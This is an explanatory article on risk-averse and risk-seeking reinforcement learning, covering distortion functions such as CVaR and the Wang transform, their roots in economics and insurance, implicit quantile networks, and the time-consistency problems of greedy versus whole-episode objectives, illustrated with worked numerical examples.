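# Risk-averse and risk-seeking reinforcement learning agents: how distortion objectives shape learned behaviour

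## What it means to distort a return distribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Designers normally train the agent to maximise its average total reward. A distortion objective instead reweights the possible totals before averaging them, giving either bad outcomes (risk aversion) or good ones (risk seeking) more weight than their probabilities alone would. The idea came into machine learning from economics and actuarial science. Researchers still disagree about where in an agent the reweighting belongs, and its effect on behaviour is not obvious in advance.

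### Agents, episodes and returns

At each step the agent observes a *state*, a description of its current situation, and picks an *action*. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, usually with some element of chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that a "model" in this field means a probability law for the next state plus a reward function. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end.

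The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Many designers discount later rewards, so the return from rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It can specify one action for each state, or it can be randomised, meaning that the agent picks among actions with set probabilities.

Many learning methods estimate the average return that follows each action in each state. They update these estimates using the Bellman equation, which says that the average return from the current state and action equals the average immediate reward plus γ times the average return from the next state. An agent can therefore update its estimates after each step instead of waiting for the episode to end. This works because averaging the average returns from the possible next states gives the overall average,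 whereas most distorted values can't be combined this way.

Two policies can have the same average return but different distributions of returns. Suppose a delivery robot can follow either of two policies. Under the first, it cuts through a crowded hall, and its return is 0 with probability 0.2 (it gets stuck), 10 with probability 0.5 (it arrives late) and 20 with probability 0.3 (it arrives early), which averages 11. Under the second, it goes round the outside and its return is always 11. Most robot owners would prefer one of these policies to the other, but an agent that maximises average return has no reason to.

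The two policies differ in their *return distribution*, the probability of each return a policy can produce. Distributional reinforcement learning methods learn this whole distribution for each action. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) point out that the spread of this distribution is intrinsic uncertainty, meaning chance that remains however well the agent knows its environment. Distorting the distribution does not address doubt about whether the agent's estimates are correct.

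### Judging a policy by the worse of two episodes

The easiest distortion to understand is to run the robot for two independent episodes under the same policy and score the policy by the worse of the two returns.

In the crowded hall, the worse of two returns is 0 if the agent gets stuck in either episode, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. It is 20 only if both episodes go well, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09, and it is 10 with the remaining probability of 0.55. The expected worse return is therefore 0.55 × 10 + 0.09 × 20 = 7.3. The outside route always returns 11, so an agent scored by the worse of two episodes goes around. The expected better return in the hall is 14.7, so an agent scored by the better episode cuts through the hall instead.

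Let F(z) be the probability that the return is z or less. In the hall, F(0) = 0.2, F(10) = 0.7 and F(20) = 1. The worst return from n independent episodes is z or less unless all n returns exceed z, so its cumulative probability is 1 − (1 − F(z))ⁿ. Taking the worst of n therefore means applying h(u) = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ to every cumulative probability and then averaging as usual. The best of n is z or less only if all n returns are, which gives h(u) = uⁿ. The exponent n need not be a whole number in either formula, and an exponent of 1.5 gives a milder distortion than 2.

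A *distortion function* is any increasing function h from [0,1] to [0,1] with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The *distorted value* of a policy is the average return after the cumulative probabilities have gone through h:

distorted value = ∫ z dh(F(z)).

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines it the same way. When there are only a few possible returns, the integral is a sum in which each return is weighted by how much h rises across that return's step in the cumulative distribution. With h(u) = 1 − (1 − u)², the cumulative probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 1 become 0.36, 0.91 and 1. The rises are 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, the same weights as in the two-episode calculation.

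An equal way to write the distorted value uses quantiles. The quantile F⁻¹(u) is the return below which a share u of episodes fall, and

distorted value = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) h′(u) du,

where h′ is the slope of h. For the hall, F⁻¹(u) is 0 up to u = 0.2, then 10 up to 0.7, then 20. The slope is h′(u) = 2(1 − u). The middle stretch contributes 10 × (0.8² − 0.3²) = 5.5 and the top stretch 20 × 0.3² = 1.8, which add up to 7.3 again.

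In the quantile form, the curvature of h matters because the slope of h sets the weight on each quantile. A concave h has a slope that falls from left to right, so low quantiles, the bad episodes, get more weight than high ones. Since the weights still sum to one, the distorted value cannot exceed the average, which is *risk aversion*. A convex h has a rising slope and overweights the good episodes, which is *risk seeking*. The straight line h(u) = u returns the plain average and is *risk-neutral*. A policy whose return never varies keeps its value under every h, which is why the outside route scored 11 each time.

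### The common families

Applied to the crowded hall, the distortions that recur in the literature give these results (weights rounded):

| Distortion | h(u) | Attitude | Weights on 0, 10, 20 | Distorted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | u | neutral | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 11.0 |
| Worst of two | 1 − (1 − u)² | averse | 0.36, 0.55, 0.09 | 7.3 |
| Best of two | u² | seeking | 0.04, 0.45, 0.51 | 14.7 |
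| CVaR at level 0.5 | min(u/0.5, 1) | averse | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 6.0 |
| Wang, η = 0.5 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.5) | averse | 0.37, 0.48, 0.15 | 7.9 |
| Wang, η = −0.5 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − 0.5) | seeking | 0.09, 0.42, 0.49 | 14.0 |
| Power, ρ = 2 | u^(1/2) | averse | 0.45, 0.39, 0.16 | 7.2 |
| Inverse-S, c = 0.71 | u^c / (u^c + (1 − u)^c)^(1/c) | mixed | 0.25, 0.34, 0.40 | 11.5 |

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average return over the worst share a of episodes, and its distortion function is h(u) = min(u/a, 1). At level 0.5, the worst half of the robot's episodes consists of the 20% of all episodes that return 0 and another 30% that return 10, so CVaR is 6. Because h is flat above a, returns in the better episodes don't affect CVaR. Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, criticise CVaR for this and for treating all outcomes below the cut-off alike.

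The Wang distortion is h(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, shifts that position by η, and turns it back into a probability. Every episode keeps some weight. Changing the sign of η switches between risk aversion and risk seeking, so experiments can use one formula for both. *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 2002) notes that if returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the distorted returns are also normal, with the same standard deviation and mean μ − ησ. In that case, η is the number of standard deviations the agent subtracts from the mean.

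Two power families are easy to confuse. Worst-of-n, h(u) = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ, raises the probability of doing better, 1 − u, to the power n. The other, h(u) = u^(1/ρ) with ρ ≥ 1, raises the cumulative probability u to the power 1/ρ. *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (Wang, 1996) lists both among its concave functions for insurers, calling the first the dual-power function and the second the proportional hazard transform.

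The inverse-S curve comes from cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose under risk. It is concave for small u and convex for large u, so it overweights the worst and best outcomes and underweights those in between. The value c = 0.71 comes from a study that fitted the curve to human choices. On the hall, the curve raises the weight of 0 from 0.20 to 0.25 and the weight of 20 from 0.30 to 0.40. Neither "risk-averse" nor "risk-seeking" accurately describes an agent that uses this curve. In *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, Diecidue and Wakker (2001) explain that economists wanted a curve like this because someone who overweights small chances of very good and very bad outcomes will buy both lottery tickets and insurance, as many people do.

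The choice of family matters most for rare disasters. Worst-of-two and the square root give similar values on the hall, 7.3 and 7.2, but they weight the worst one episode in ten thousand very differently. Worst-of-two gives it a weight of about 0.0002, twice its probability, while the square root gives it 0.01, a hundred times its probability. The Wang distortion with η = 0.5 gives it roughly six times its probability. These differences come from the slope of h at zero, which equals n for worst-of-n and 1/a for CVaR, and is infinite for the square root and for any Wang distortion with positive η.

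In 1996, Wang used seven families of concave functions to price two insured losses, each with a mean of 1. The first loss was 4 with probability one quarter and otherwise zero. The second had a tail so heavy that its variance was infinite. Wang tuned each family to price the first loss at 1.3, then used it to price the second. Only the proportional hazard transform, the one family with an infinite slope at zero, gave the second loss a price above 1.3. Two risk-averse objectives can therefore value ordinary gambles similarly but catastrophes differently, so calling an agent "risk-averse" does not specify how it treats catastrophes.

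### Reading formulas from different papers

Here h always acts on the cumulative probability of returns, counted from the worst return upward. A concave h is risk-averse, a convex h is risk-seeking, and the Wang distortion is risk-averse when η is positive. Many papers use other conventions, under which the same formula can express the opposite risk preference.

Implicit quantile networks, a method for learning return distributions, are the case that a reader of the machine learning literature will meet first. Dabney and colleagues draw a quantile level τ at random between 0 and 1, pass it through a function β, and look up the return at the quantile β(τ). Averaging over many draws gives a distorted value, but the h that produces the same value is the inverse of β. Their CVaR formula is ητ, for example, and its inverse is the min(u/η, 1) of the table. The consequences for the other families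 are these:

- Their Wang parameter has the opposite sign. Negative η is averse in their paper, and the setting that they call Wang(1.5) is risk-seeking.
- Their power formula turns, on inversion, into worst-of-n when their η is negative and best-of-n when it is positive, with n = 1 + |η|.
- Their prospect-theory curve has the usual inverse-S formula but acts on τ. It therefore shrinks the influence of both tails, whereas the same curve in the role of h enlarges it.

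The paper also states the distorted value as an integral of the quantiles against dβ, which would be right only if β were h. Its formulas and labels for the individual families, however, are consistent with β being the inverse of h.

Other papers, such as Vijayan and Prashanth's, apply the distortion function g to 1 − F, the probability of a return greater than z. This is equivalent to applying h(u) = 1 − g(1 − u) to F, so a concave g corresponds to a convex h, and vice versa. The functions they list are all concave, including the dual-power function g(s) = 1 − (1 − s)^r. Applying this function to 1 − F gives the expected best return of r episodes, so an agent that maximises it is risk-seeking. The paper introduces concave functions through properties that are desirable "from a risk aversion viewpoint", but those properties belong to measures of loss, where a larger number is worse.

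Losses also explain why the sign varies in the insurance literature. A loss is a negative return, so the worst outcomes are at the top of its distribution. *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 1999) is the working paper behind the 2000 journal article that gave the Wang distortion its name. In its abstract, Wang instructs users to apply the operator with opposite signs to assets and liabilities. The 2002 restatement applies the operator to the cumulative distribution of a gain, with the same sign convention as h here.

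### Where the idea comes from

Economists had tried to reweight probabilities long before 1980, but the obvious method, in which an outcome's weight depends only on its probability, fails. Diecidue and Wakker prove that if such weights always sum to one, they must equal the probabilities, so no distortion remains. Earlier authors had dropped this requirement, but under their models people would sometimes prefer a lottery to another that was better in every respect.

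The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in work published in 1981 and 1982. In his rank-dependent utility, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on its rank among the possible outcomes. Diecidue and Wakker illustrate this with a pessimist who faces 10, 20 or 30 with equal chances and gives them weights of, say, one half, one third and one sixth. If the 20 becomes a 0, 10 is no longer the worst outcome, so the pessimist gives it less weight although its probability has not changed. Cumulative probability measures rank, so h acts on F rather than on each probability separately.

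Quiggin's theory has two curves, one for the weights and one for the utility of money. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) drops the utility curve, so the weights alone represent the attitude to risk. The distorted value in reinforcement learning applies Yaari's theory to returns instead of payments.

The same formula also arose in insurance pricing. Insurers often sell cover in layers, such as the part of a loss between one million and two million. The expected cost of a thin layer at height t is proportional to the probability S(t) that the loss exceeds t. In 1996, Wang proposed basing the premium on g(S(t)) instead, where g is concave. Because g(u)/u rises as u falls, the higher layers, which rarely pay out, carry a proportionally larger surcharge, as a cautious insurer would want. The premiums for the layers also add up exactly to the premium for the whole. High losses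 correspond to low returns, so g is the same function as the h of a risk-averse agent.

### The axiom that Yaari replaced

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, holds that a consistent chooser maximises the average of some utility function of the outcome. This follows from a short list of axioms, of which *independence* is the relevant one here. If a chooser prefers X to Y, then for any third prospect Z and any probability p, the chooser also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". The prospects are mixed by probability, as if a weighted coin decided which one the chooser gets, and the shared Z should not affect the choice.

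Yaari kept the other requirements. EconPort's *The Dual Theory* lists them: only the distribution of payments matters, preferences are complete and consistent, they are continuous, and a prospect that pays more at every quantile is at least as good. Yaari replaced independence with an axiom about mixing payments. If the chooser prefers X to Y, they also prefer a blend of X and Z to the same blend of Y and Z, where each quantile of the X–Z blend pays p times X's payment plus 1 − p times Z's. The blend pairs the worst of X with the worst of Z and the best with the best, so neither can hedge the other. Ordinary independence mixes the distribution functions F_X and F_Z, whereas Yaari's version mixes their inverses, F_X⁻¹ and F_Z⁻¹.

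A chooser who satisfies the modified list behaves exactly as if maximising a distorted value for some h. *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks* (Galichon and Henry, 2021) extends the result to prospects with several dimensions, where the chooser also acts as if adding up weighted quantiles. The distorted value is therefore linear in the returns. Doubling every reward doubles it, and adding a fixed bonus raises it by the same amount, so neither changes which policy is best.

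After the exchange of axioms, an agent's preference between two prospects can reverse when both are mixed with the same third prospect. Suppose the objective is worst-of-two, X is a sure return of 7, and Y is 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. X is worth 7 and Y is worth 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, so the agent prefers X. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, and the agent gets 10 on heads and its chosen prospect on tails. The option with X pays 7 or 10 with equal probability and is worth 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.75. The option with Y pays 10 with probability 0.9 and is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, so the agent now prefers Y. If the agent instead receives half its chosen prospect plus half of a sure 10, Yaari's axiom applies and the agent still prefers the option with X, which is worth 8.5 against 8.2.

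No utility function can produce the reversal, because every expected-utility maximiser satisfies independence. Utility functions and distortions can both make an agent cautious, but they can lead to different choices when chance events come before a choice, as they nearly always do for an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment. Dabney and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they call the two "two fundamentally equivalent approaches" to risk sensitivity.

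## The view that risk attitude is a setting on a trained agent

The simplest way to set an agent's risk attitude is to change how it chooses actions after training. A distributional agent already estimates every quantile of the return from each action. The designer can make it more cautious by giving the low quantiles more weight, or bolder by giving the high ones more weight, without redesigning the rewards or training a second agent.

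For example, once the delivery robot's network has learned the return distributions of its two routes, the robot goes round the hall if it averages only the lower half of the quantiles and cuts through the hall if it uses the best-of-two weighting. The same trained network supports both choices, so an operator could switch between them during a working day.

Dabney and colleagues gave this idea its standard form with the implicit quantile network.

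### From a quantile level to a return

The network extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari games from screen images by estimating the average return of each action. In DQN, convolutional layers turn the image into a list of numbers ψ(x) that describes the state x, and further layers f turn that list into one estimate per action. The implicit quantile network adds a component φ that takes in a quantile level τ. It computes 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, and passes them through a small learned layer to get a list as long as ψ(x). The network then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and feeds the product to f:

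Z_τ(x, a) ≈ f(ψ(x) ⊙ φ(τ))_a.

The output for action a estimates the τ-quantile of the return from state x onward if the agent takes a now. Because τ is an input, the designer can choose any quantile level between 0 and 1, whereas an earlier method, QR-DQN, had a separate output for each of a fixed set of levels.

An agent never observes a quantile, only single transitions, so the training has to recover quantiles from samples. For an observed step from x to x′ with reward r, the algorithm draws several levels τ and several levels τ′ uniformly between 0 and 1. For each pair it computes the error

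δ = r + γ Z_τ′(x′, a′) − Z_τ(x, a),

where a′ is the action the agent would take next. The first two terms form the target, a sample of the return as it looks one step later, and the last term is the estimate to be corrected.

The *quantile regression loss* multiplies the size of the error by τ if the target lies above the estimate and by 1 − τ if it lies below. At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is too high therefore costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Training pushes the estimate down until

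τ × P(target above) = (1 − τ) × P(target below),

which holds when a share τ of the targets lies below the estimate, as the definition of a quantile requires. In practice the loss is quadratic for small errors, which keeps the updates smooth. Dabney and colleagues found that eight draws each of τ and τ′ per update were enough for most of the long-run benefit.

### Acting on the distorted value

To choose an action, the agent draws 32 levels uniformly, passes each through the function β, averages the network's outputs at the resulting levels, and takes the action with the highest average. Since β is the inverse of h, the resulting levels have h as their cumulative distribution function. For CVaR at level a, the agent draws levels between 0 and a. For worst-of-two, it could draw two levels and keep the lower one. The agent then follows the *greedy distorted policy*, which in each state takes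 the action whose estimated future return has the highest distorted value.

The same policy also picks a′ in the learning target, so the network learns the returns of an agent that keeps acting on its risk attitude in later states. The algorithm still samples the levels τ′ uniformly, so the network learns the undistorted distribution of those returns. If the algorithm distorted τ′ as well, the distortion would compound from step to step.

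The way Dabney and colleagues trained their agents complicates the claim that risk attitude is only a setting. They changed the policy during training as well as in use, so each agent learned under its own distortion. If a designer instead trains one network neutrally and applies CVaR only afterwards, the cautious agent relies on predictions of what will happen if it ignores risk from the next step on.

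In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an implicit quantile network with a risk-neutral objective to steer a simulated boat among obstacles and unseen vortices, then changed only the CVaR level. In the easiest of their three settings, the boat reached its goal in 92.7% of runs at level 1 (neutral) and 92.0% at level 0.75, but in only 54.7% at 0.5 and 30.7% at 0.25. Few of the failures were timeouts, and most were collisions or departures from the permitted area, which a cautious CVaR level should prevent.

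The mismatch between training and use is probably only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with randomly varied quantile weights that gradually moved towards neutral during training. At level 0.5 it succeeded in 94.7% of runs, far more often than the neutrally trained network, but at level 0.25 it succeeded in only 8.7%. They suggest that a level this low discards too much of what the network has learned about the other three quarters of the distribution.

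### Continuous actions and an adjustable policy

A greedy choice requires a list of actions to compare, which a robot arm lacks because its joints can take any position in a range. Continuous controllers therefore use two networks, a *critic* that learns the return distribution and a policy network that outputs the action. In the simplest version, training adjusts the policy network to raise the critic's distorted value. Zhou and colleagues built a baseline of this kind, IQTD3, by giving a standard continuous-control algorithm implicit quantile critics.

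The policy network can also take the risk parameter as an input. During training, the algorithm draws the parameter at random, so the policy learns a range of risk attitudes. After training, an operator or a planning program supplies the value. This makes risk attitude more like a setting than it is in a network trained only to be risk-neutral, because training covered the different risk levels.

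In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) apply this design to a simulated Toyota robot with a wheeled base and an arm. The robot must either reach a target among static obstacles and a moving cylinder or pick up a cube. Training has two phases.

In the first phase, a *teacher* policy learns with information that a real robot would not have, such as an exact scan of the heights around it. Its critic estimates 200 quantiles φ₁(s), …, φ₂₀₀(s) of the return from state s. The training algorithm turns them into a distorted value,

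V(s) = Σₖ [h(k/200) − h((k − 1)/200)] φₖ(s),

with h either the Wang distortion or CVaR, in the same sign convention as here. It uses V to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. For the Wang distortion it draws the parameter uniformly from −1 (risk-seeking) to 1 (risk-averse).

In the second phase, a *student* policy learns to copy the teacher's actions from what the robot can sense, mainly depth images from a camera on its head. The student also receives the risk parameter. At first the teacher controls the robot while the student learns to interpret the images. Then the student takes control and learns to match the actions the teacher would take in the situations the student reaches. Groom and colleagues also tried to train a policy directly on depth images, but it failed to learn, probably because rendering the images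 used so much memory that few simulations could run in parallel.

The policy receives the risk parameter but the critic does not, so the critic predicts one return distribution for the whole mix of risk attitudes in training. At a cautious setting, its value estimates therefore partly reflect how the policy behaves at less cautious settings. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier method, RC-DSAC, that gives the parameter to both networks.

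The student performed comparably to risk-neutral policies, and on one difficult version of the picking task, cautious settings improved the worst fifth of its returns. But risk-aware behaviour deteriorated at both ends of the Wang range, and performance collapsed at CVaR levels below 0.05, where the value depends on a small and noisy part of the critic's estimate. No CVaR policy learned the picking task. Groom and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

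### What the greedy policy fails to optimise

The main objection is that nobody can say what these agents maximise. It starts from the reversal in the coin-toss example. An agent scored by the worst of two episodes prefers the sure 7 to the gamble when it considers that choice alone, but before the toss it does better to plan on gambling after tails. Once tails has come up, the greedy agent considers only future rewards, so it takes the sure 7 and follows the plan that scored worse before the toss.

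Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that this kind of conflict can arise with CVaR. They used small counterexamples to show that the greedy distorted policy can fail to maximise either of two objectives that it might be thought to maximise. The whole-episode objective is the CVaR of the total return, measured from the start. The nested objective applies CVaR again at every step to the value of what follows. The following numbers satisfy their conditions, with CVaR at level 0.2 throughout.

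In the first example, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.05 and a two-stage gamble. The first stage pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to a second stage, which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. The total is 0 only if both stages fail, which has probability 0.09, so the worst fifth of episodes averages (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1)/0.2 = 0.55. The greedy agent evaluates the gamble by this distribution of totals and takes it. Under the nested objective, the second stage is worth 0, because failure there has probability 0.3 and fills the worst fifth. The first stage is then also worth 0, because the agent reaches the second stage with probability 0.3. The nested optimum is therefore the sure 0.05, which the greedy agent does not choose.

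In the second example, the first stage happens whatever the agent does, and the agent gets a choice only if that stage fails. It can then take a sure 0.05 or gamble on the second stage. At the start of the episode, a plan to gamble is worth 0.55, as before, and a plan to take the sure amount is worth 0.05. But at the moment of choice, the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all zeros, so the greedy agent takes the 0.05, and this time it misses the whole-episode optimum by a factor of eleven.

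The second example goes wrong because the level stays fixed. When the agent chooses, it is already in the unluckiest 30% of episodes. The worst 20% of all episodes make up two thirds of these, so the level that serves the original objective is now 0.67, and at that level the gamble is again worth 0.55. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) works through a similar case in which a level of 0.4 at the start becomes 0.5 in one later state and 0.25 in another. A greedy agent applies the same level in every state, so its choices in different states don't form a consistent plan.

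Researchers have been slow to recognise this result. Rawat writes in the 2026 survey that non-uniform sampling of quantile levels "yields policies that maximize the distortion risk measure". That is true of a single decision, but Lim and Malik's examples show that it fails with two stages. Groom and colleagues describe distributional methods as the usual way to apply a risk measure recursively, which suggests the nested objective, but their formula distorts the whole future return once in each state. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) slightly overstate the problem in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, where they write that the affected methods learn policies optimal for neither objective. Lim and Malik proved only that this can happen. Muni and colleagues also list the walking-robot work that supplied Groom and colleagues' training algorithm among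 the affected methods. That algorithm adjusts a policy network gradually instead of picking the greedy action, so the counterexamples don't directly apply to it.

### Updates that make the policy worse

An agent with an unclear objective might still be acceptable if more training reliably improved it. Training does so when the objective is the ordinary average return, because each round of exact updates shrinks the largest error in the estimated averages to at most γ times its previous size, and switching to a better action in a later state never lowers the average return from an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues proved that neither guarantee holds in general for the distorted value of the return, unless the distortion leaves the average essentially unchanged.

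Their example has two decisions in a row. At each, the agent can pay 5 or take a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The objective is CVaR at level 0.1. These are the plans that matter:

| Plan | Possible returns | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble twice | 200 (0.81), 90 (0.18), −20 (0.01) | 79 |
| Gamble, then pay | 95 (0.9), −15 (0.1) | −15 |
| Pay twice | −10 (certain) | −10 |

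Zhou and colleagues print 7.9 for the first plan, because they left out the division by 0.1.

Suppose the agent starts with the best plan and has learned its return distribution perfectly. At the second decision, the worst tenth of the gamble is −10 and paying costs 5, so the greedy update switches to paying. This lowers the distorted value from the start from 79 to −15. In the next round, the agent compares gambling and then paying (−15) with paying twice (−10), so it switches to paying at the first decision too and stays with that plan. The loss has no upper limit, because raising the prize from 100 to a million would not change either switch.

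The agent in the example does settle, but on the wrong policy. When an episode has a fixed number of steps, the greedy choices settle from the last step backwards, an order Zhou and colleagues observed in a grid-world experiment. In tasks where the agent can return to the same state many times, there is no last step to start from, and the argument that guarantees convergence for averages doesn't apply. Dabney and colleagues listed convergence under distorted values as an open question.

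### Why designers use it anyway

Those who use greedy distortion can reply that it takes almost no extra work, because it changes which quantile levels the agent averages but not the network or the loss. Methods that optimise the whole-episode CVaR generally have to track the reward collected so far as part of the state, which gives the agent more situations to learn about. The greedy method also lets a designer adjust caution from moment to moment. One controller that Zhang and colleagues tested lowers its CVaR level as the boat gets closer to an obstacle, although in their trials this did about as well as keeping the level risk-neutral.

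The counterexamples also depend on chance events that happen before a choice. If nothing random has happened yet, the reward so far is a known amount, so it shifts the distorted value of every option equally and cannot change their order. Some designers may also not want earlier rewards to affect later choices. A robot near a person should arguably be as careful after a run of high rewards as after a run of low ones, and a fixed rule about the remaining return does not depend on earlier rewards. Such a designer has to tune the risk level by experiment, because an agent set to CVaR 0.2 does not necessarily maximise the average return of its worst fifth of episodes.

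The greedy method often performs well in experiments. Moghimi and Ku compared it with two methods for the whole-episode objective on a simulated trading task. At level 0.2 the greedy agent had the best CVaR of the three, −0.17 against −0.21 and −0.27. At level 0.5 it had the worst, 0.14 against 0.27 and 0.28. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft in wind, it ranked second at both levels, but results varied so much between training runs that the ranking means little. Errors in learning can evidently affect results as much as the choice of objective does.

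The method is most likely to go wrong when an episode contains many separate gambles whose outcomes partly cancel out. Lim and Malik built a three-step task in which the agent picks, at each step, either a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 or a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over three steps, the differences in mean add up while good and bad luck partly offset each other, so picking the riskier reward throughout is better at CVaR levels above about 0.63. But at the last step the greedy agent considers only that step's gamble, so it picks the safer reward at any level below about 0.83.

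## The view that risk should be judged over the whole episode

A company that runs delivery robots judges them by finished trips. It cares much more about how many trips went badly, and how badly, than about when the trouble came. On this view, the designer should use the whole-episode objective, usually called a static risk measure, which applies the distortion only once.

The main attraction of judging risk over the whole episode is that people can understand and check the result. If an agent has a whole-episode CVaR of 6 at level 0.05, its worst 5% of episodes have an average return of 6, and anyone with a record of past returns can check this by sorting them and averaging the lowest 5%. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority.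 A patient who would give up a little of the typical benefit to avoid that harm is considering the outcome of the whole treatment. Muni and colleagues add that an objective that reapplies the distortion at every step need not measure the lower tail of the total return.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

A coin toss shows a drawback of this objective, here CVaR at level 0.5. Heads pays 20 and ends the episode. On tails, the agent chooses between 4 for sure and a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal chances.

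| Plan for tails | Possible returns | CVaR at 0.5 before the toss | CVaR at 0.5 after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 4 | 20 (0.5), 4 (0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 20 (0.5), 10 (0.25), 0 (0.25) | 5 | 0 |

Before the toss, the worse half of all episodes is the half where the coin lands tails, so the agent compares the gamble's average of 5 with the sure 4 and plans to gamble. If it recomputes after tails, CVaR at 0.5 covers only the worse half of the gamble, which returns 0, and the agent takes the 4. The plan that was best before the toss is no longer best after tails, so the objective is not *time-consistent*.

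A risk-averse agent that keeps to its plan will take the riskier option after bad luck. Someone who watched only the second half of the episode would see it turn down a certain reward of 4 for a gamble with an even chance of no reward, and might reasonably conclude that it is risk-seeking.

The conflict arises at any CVaR level between about 0.42 and 0.83. Before the toss, gambling is the better plan at any level above the lower figure, but after tails it is better only above the higher one. Other distortions can produce the same kind of reversal, as worst-of-two did in the earlier choice between a sure 7 and a gamble on 10.

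Risk-seeking agents have the opposite problem. Suppose tails pays nothing, and on heads the agent chooses between 16 for sure and an even chance of 20 or 10. An agent that maximises the average of its best half of episodes plans to take the 16, because its best half are the episodes with heads, where the gamble averages 15. If it recomputes after heads comes up, it will gamble, because the best half of the gamble's outcomes now pays 20, but if it keeps to its plan, it will play safe after good luck.

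Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker example where the objective is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. The best plan gains 0.7 on that measure and the runner-up gains 0. But in one later state, the best plan requires an action whose worst tenth of outcomes averages a loss of 2, although another action there would break even. Coache et al. call such plans *precommitment strategies* because the agent has to commit to them in advance.

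A program can commit to a plan more easily than a person can, because a trained policy is a fixed rule. A robot that follows the policy will gamble after tails without reconsidering. But a program that replans during the episode, and applies the original CVaR level afresh each time, will take the 4 and end up with a whole-episode CVaR of 4 instead of 5.

A defender of the whole-episode view can say that the gamble after tails is not a mistake, because the designer asked for the best average over the worse half of episodes and the gamble achieves it. A designer who dislikes the result probably cares about a smaller and worse share of episodes, and at a level of 0.4 the best plan does take the 4. The harder objection is that the best choice depends on where an episode begins. If the designer counts the choice after tails as its own episode, taking the 4 is best under the same objective. A delivery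 trip has a natural start and end, but for a robot that works all day the designer has to decide whether an episode is a trip, a shift or a year, and that decision changes what the robot does.

### Why the agent must remember its rewards

In the coin example, the agent can tell from its current state that the coin landed tails. In general, different histories can lead to the same state, and then the best action may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected.

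In a modified version of the example, heads pays 7, tails pays nothing, and in either case the agent chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The objective is still CVaR at level 0.5.

| After heads | After tails | Possible returns | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 11 (0.5), 4 (0.5) | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 17, 10, 7, 0 (0.25 each) | 3.5 |
| Gamble | Sure 4 | 17 (0.25), 7 (0.25), 4 (0.5) | 4 |
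| Sure 4 | Gamble | 11 (0.5), 10 (0.25), 0 (0.25) | 5 |

The best plan is to play safe after heads and gamble after tails, but a policy that ignores the 7 cannot do this. Choosing at random does not help either. If the agent gambles with probability p after both heads and tails, the CVaR is 4 − p/2, so the highest CVaR it can achieve without memory is 4.

An agent that maximises average return does not need to remember earlier rewards, because they add the same amount to the average of every option. Under CVaR, earlier rewards determine which later outcomes fall in the worse half of all episodes. After heads, even a small further reward keeps the agent out of that half, but losing the gamble would put it back in. After tails, the agent is in the worse half unless it wins 10, and even the 10 counts towards that half's average.

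### Planning with a target

Remembering a whole history would be impractical, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, showed that for CVaR one extra number is enough. They started from a formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev had published in 2000. Written for a return G, it is

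CVaR at level a = max over b of { b − E[(b − G)₊] / a },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number b acts as a target, and (b − G)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of it. The maximum occurs when b is the a-quantile of the return.

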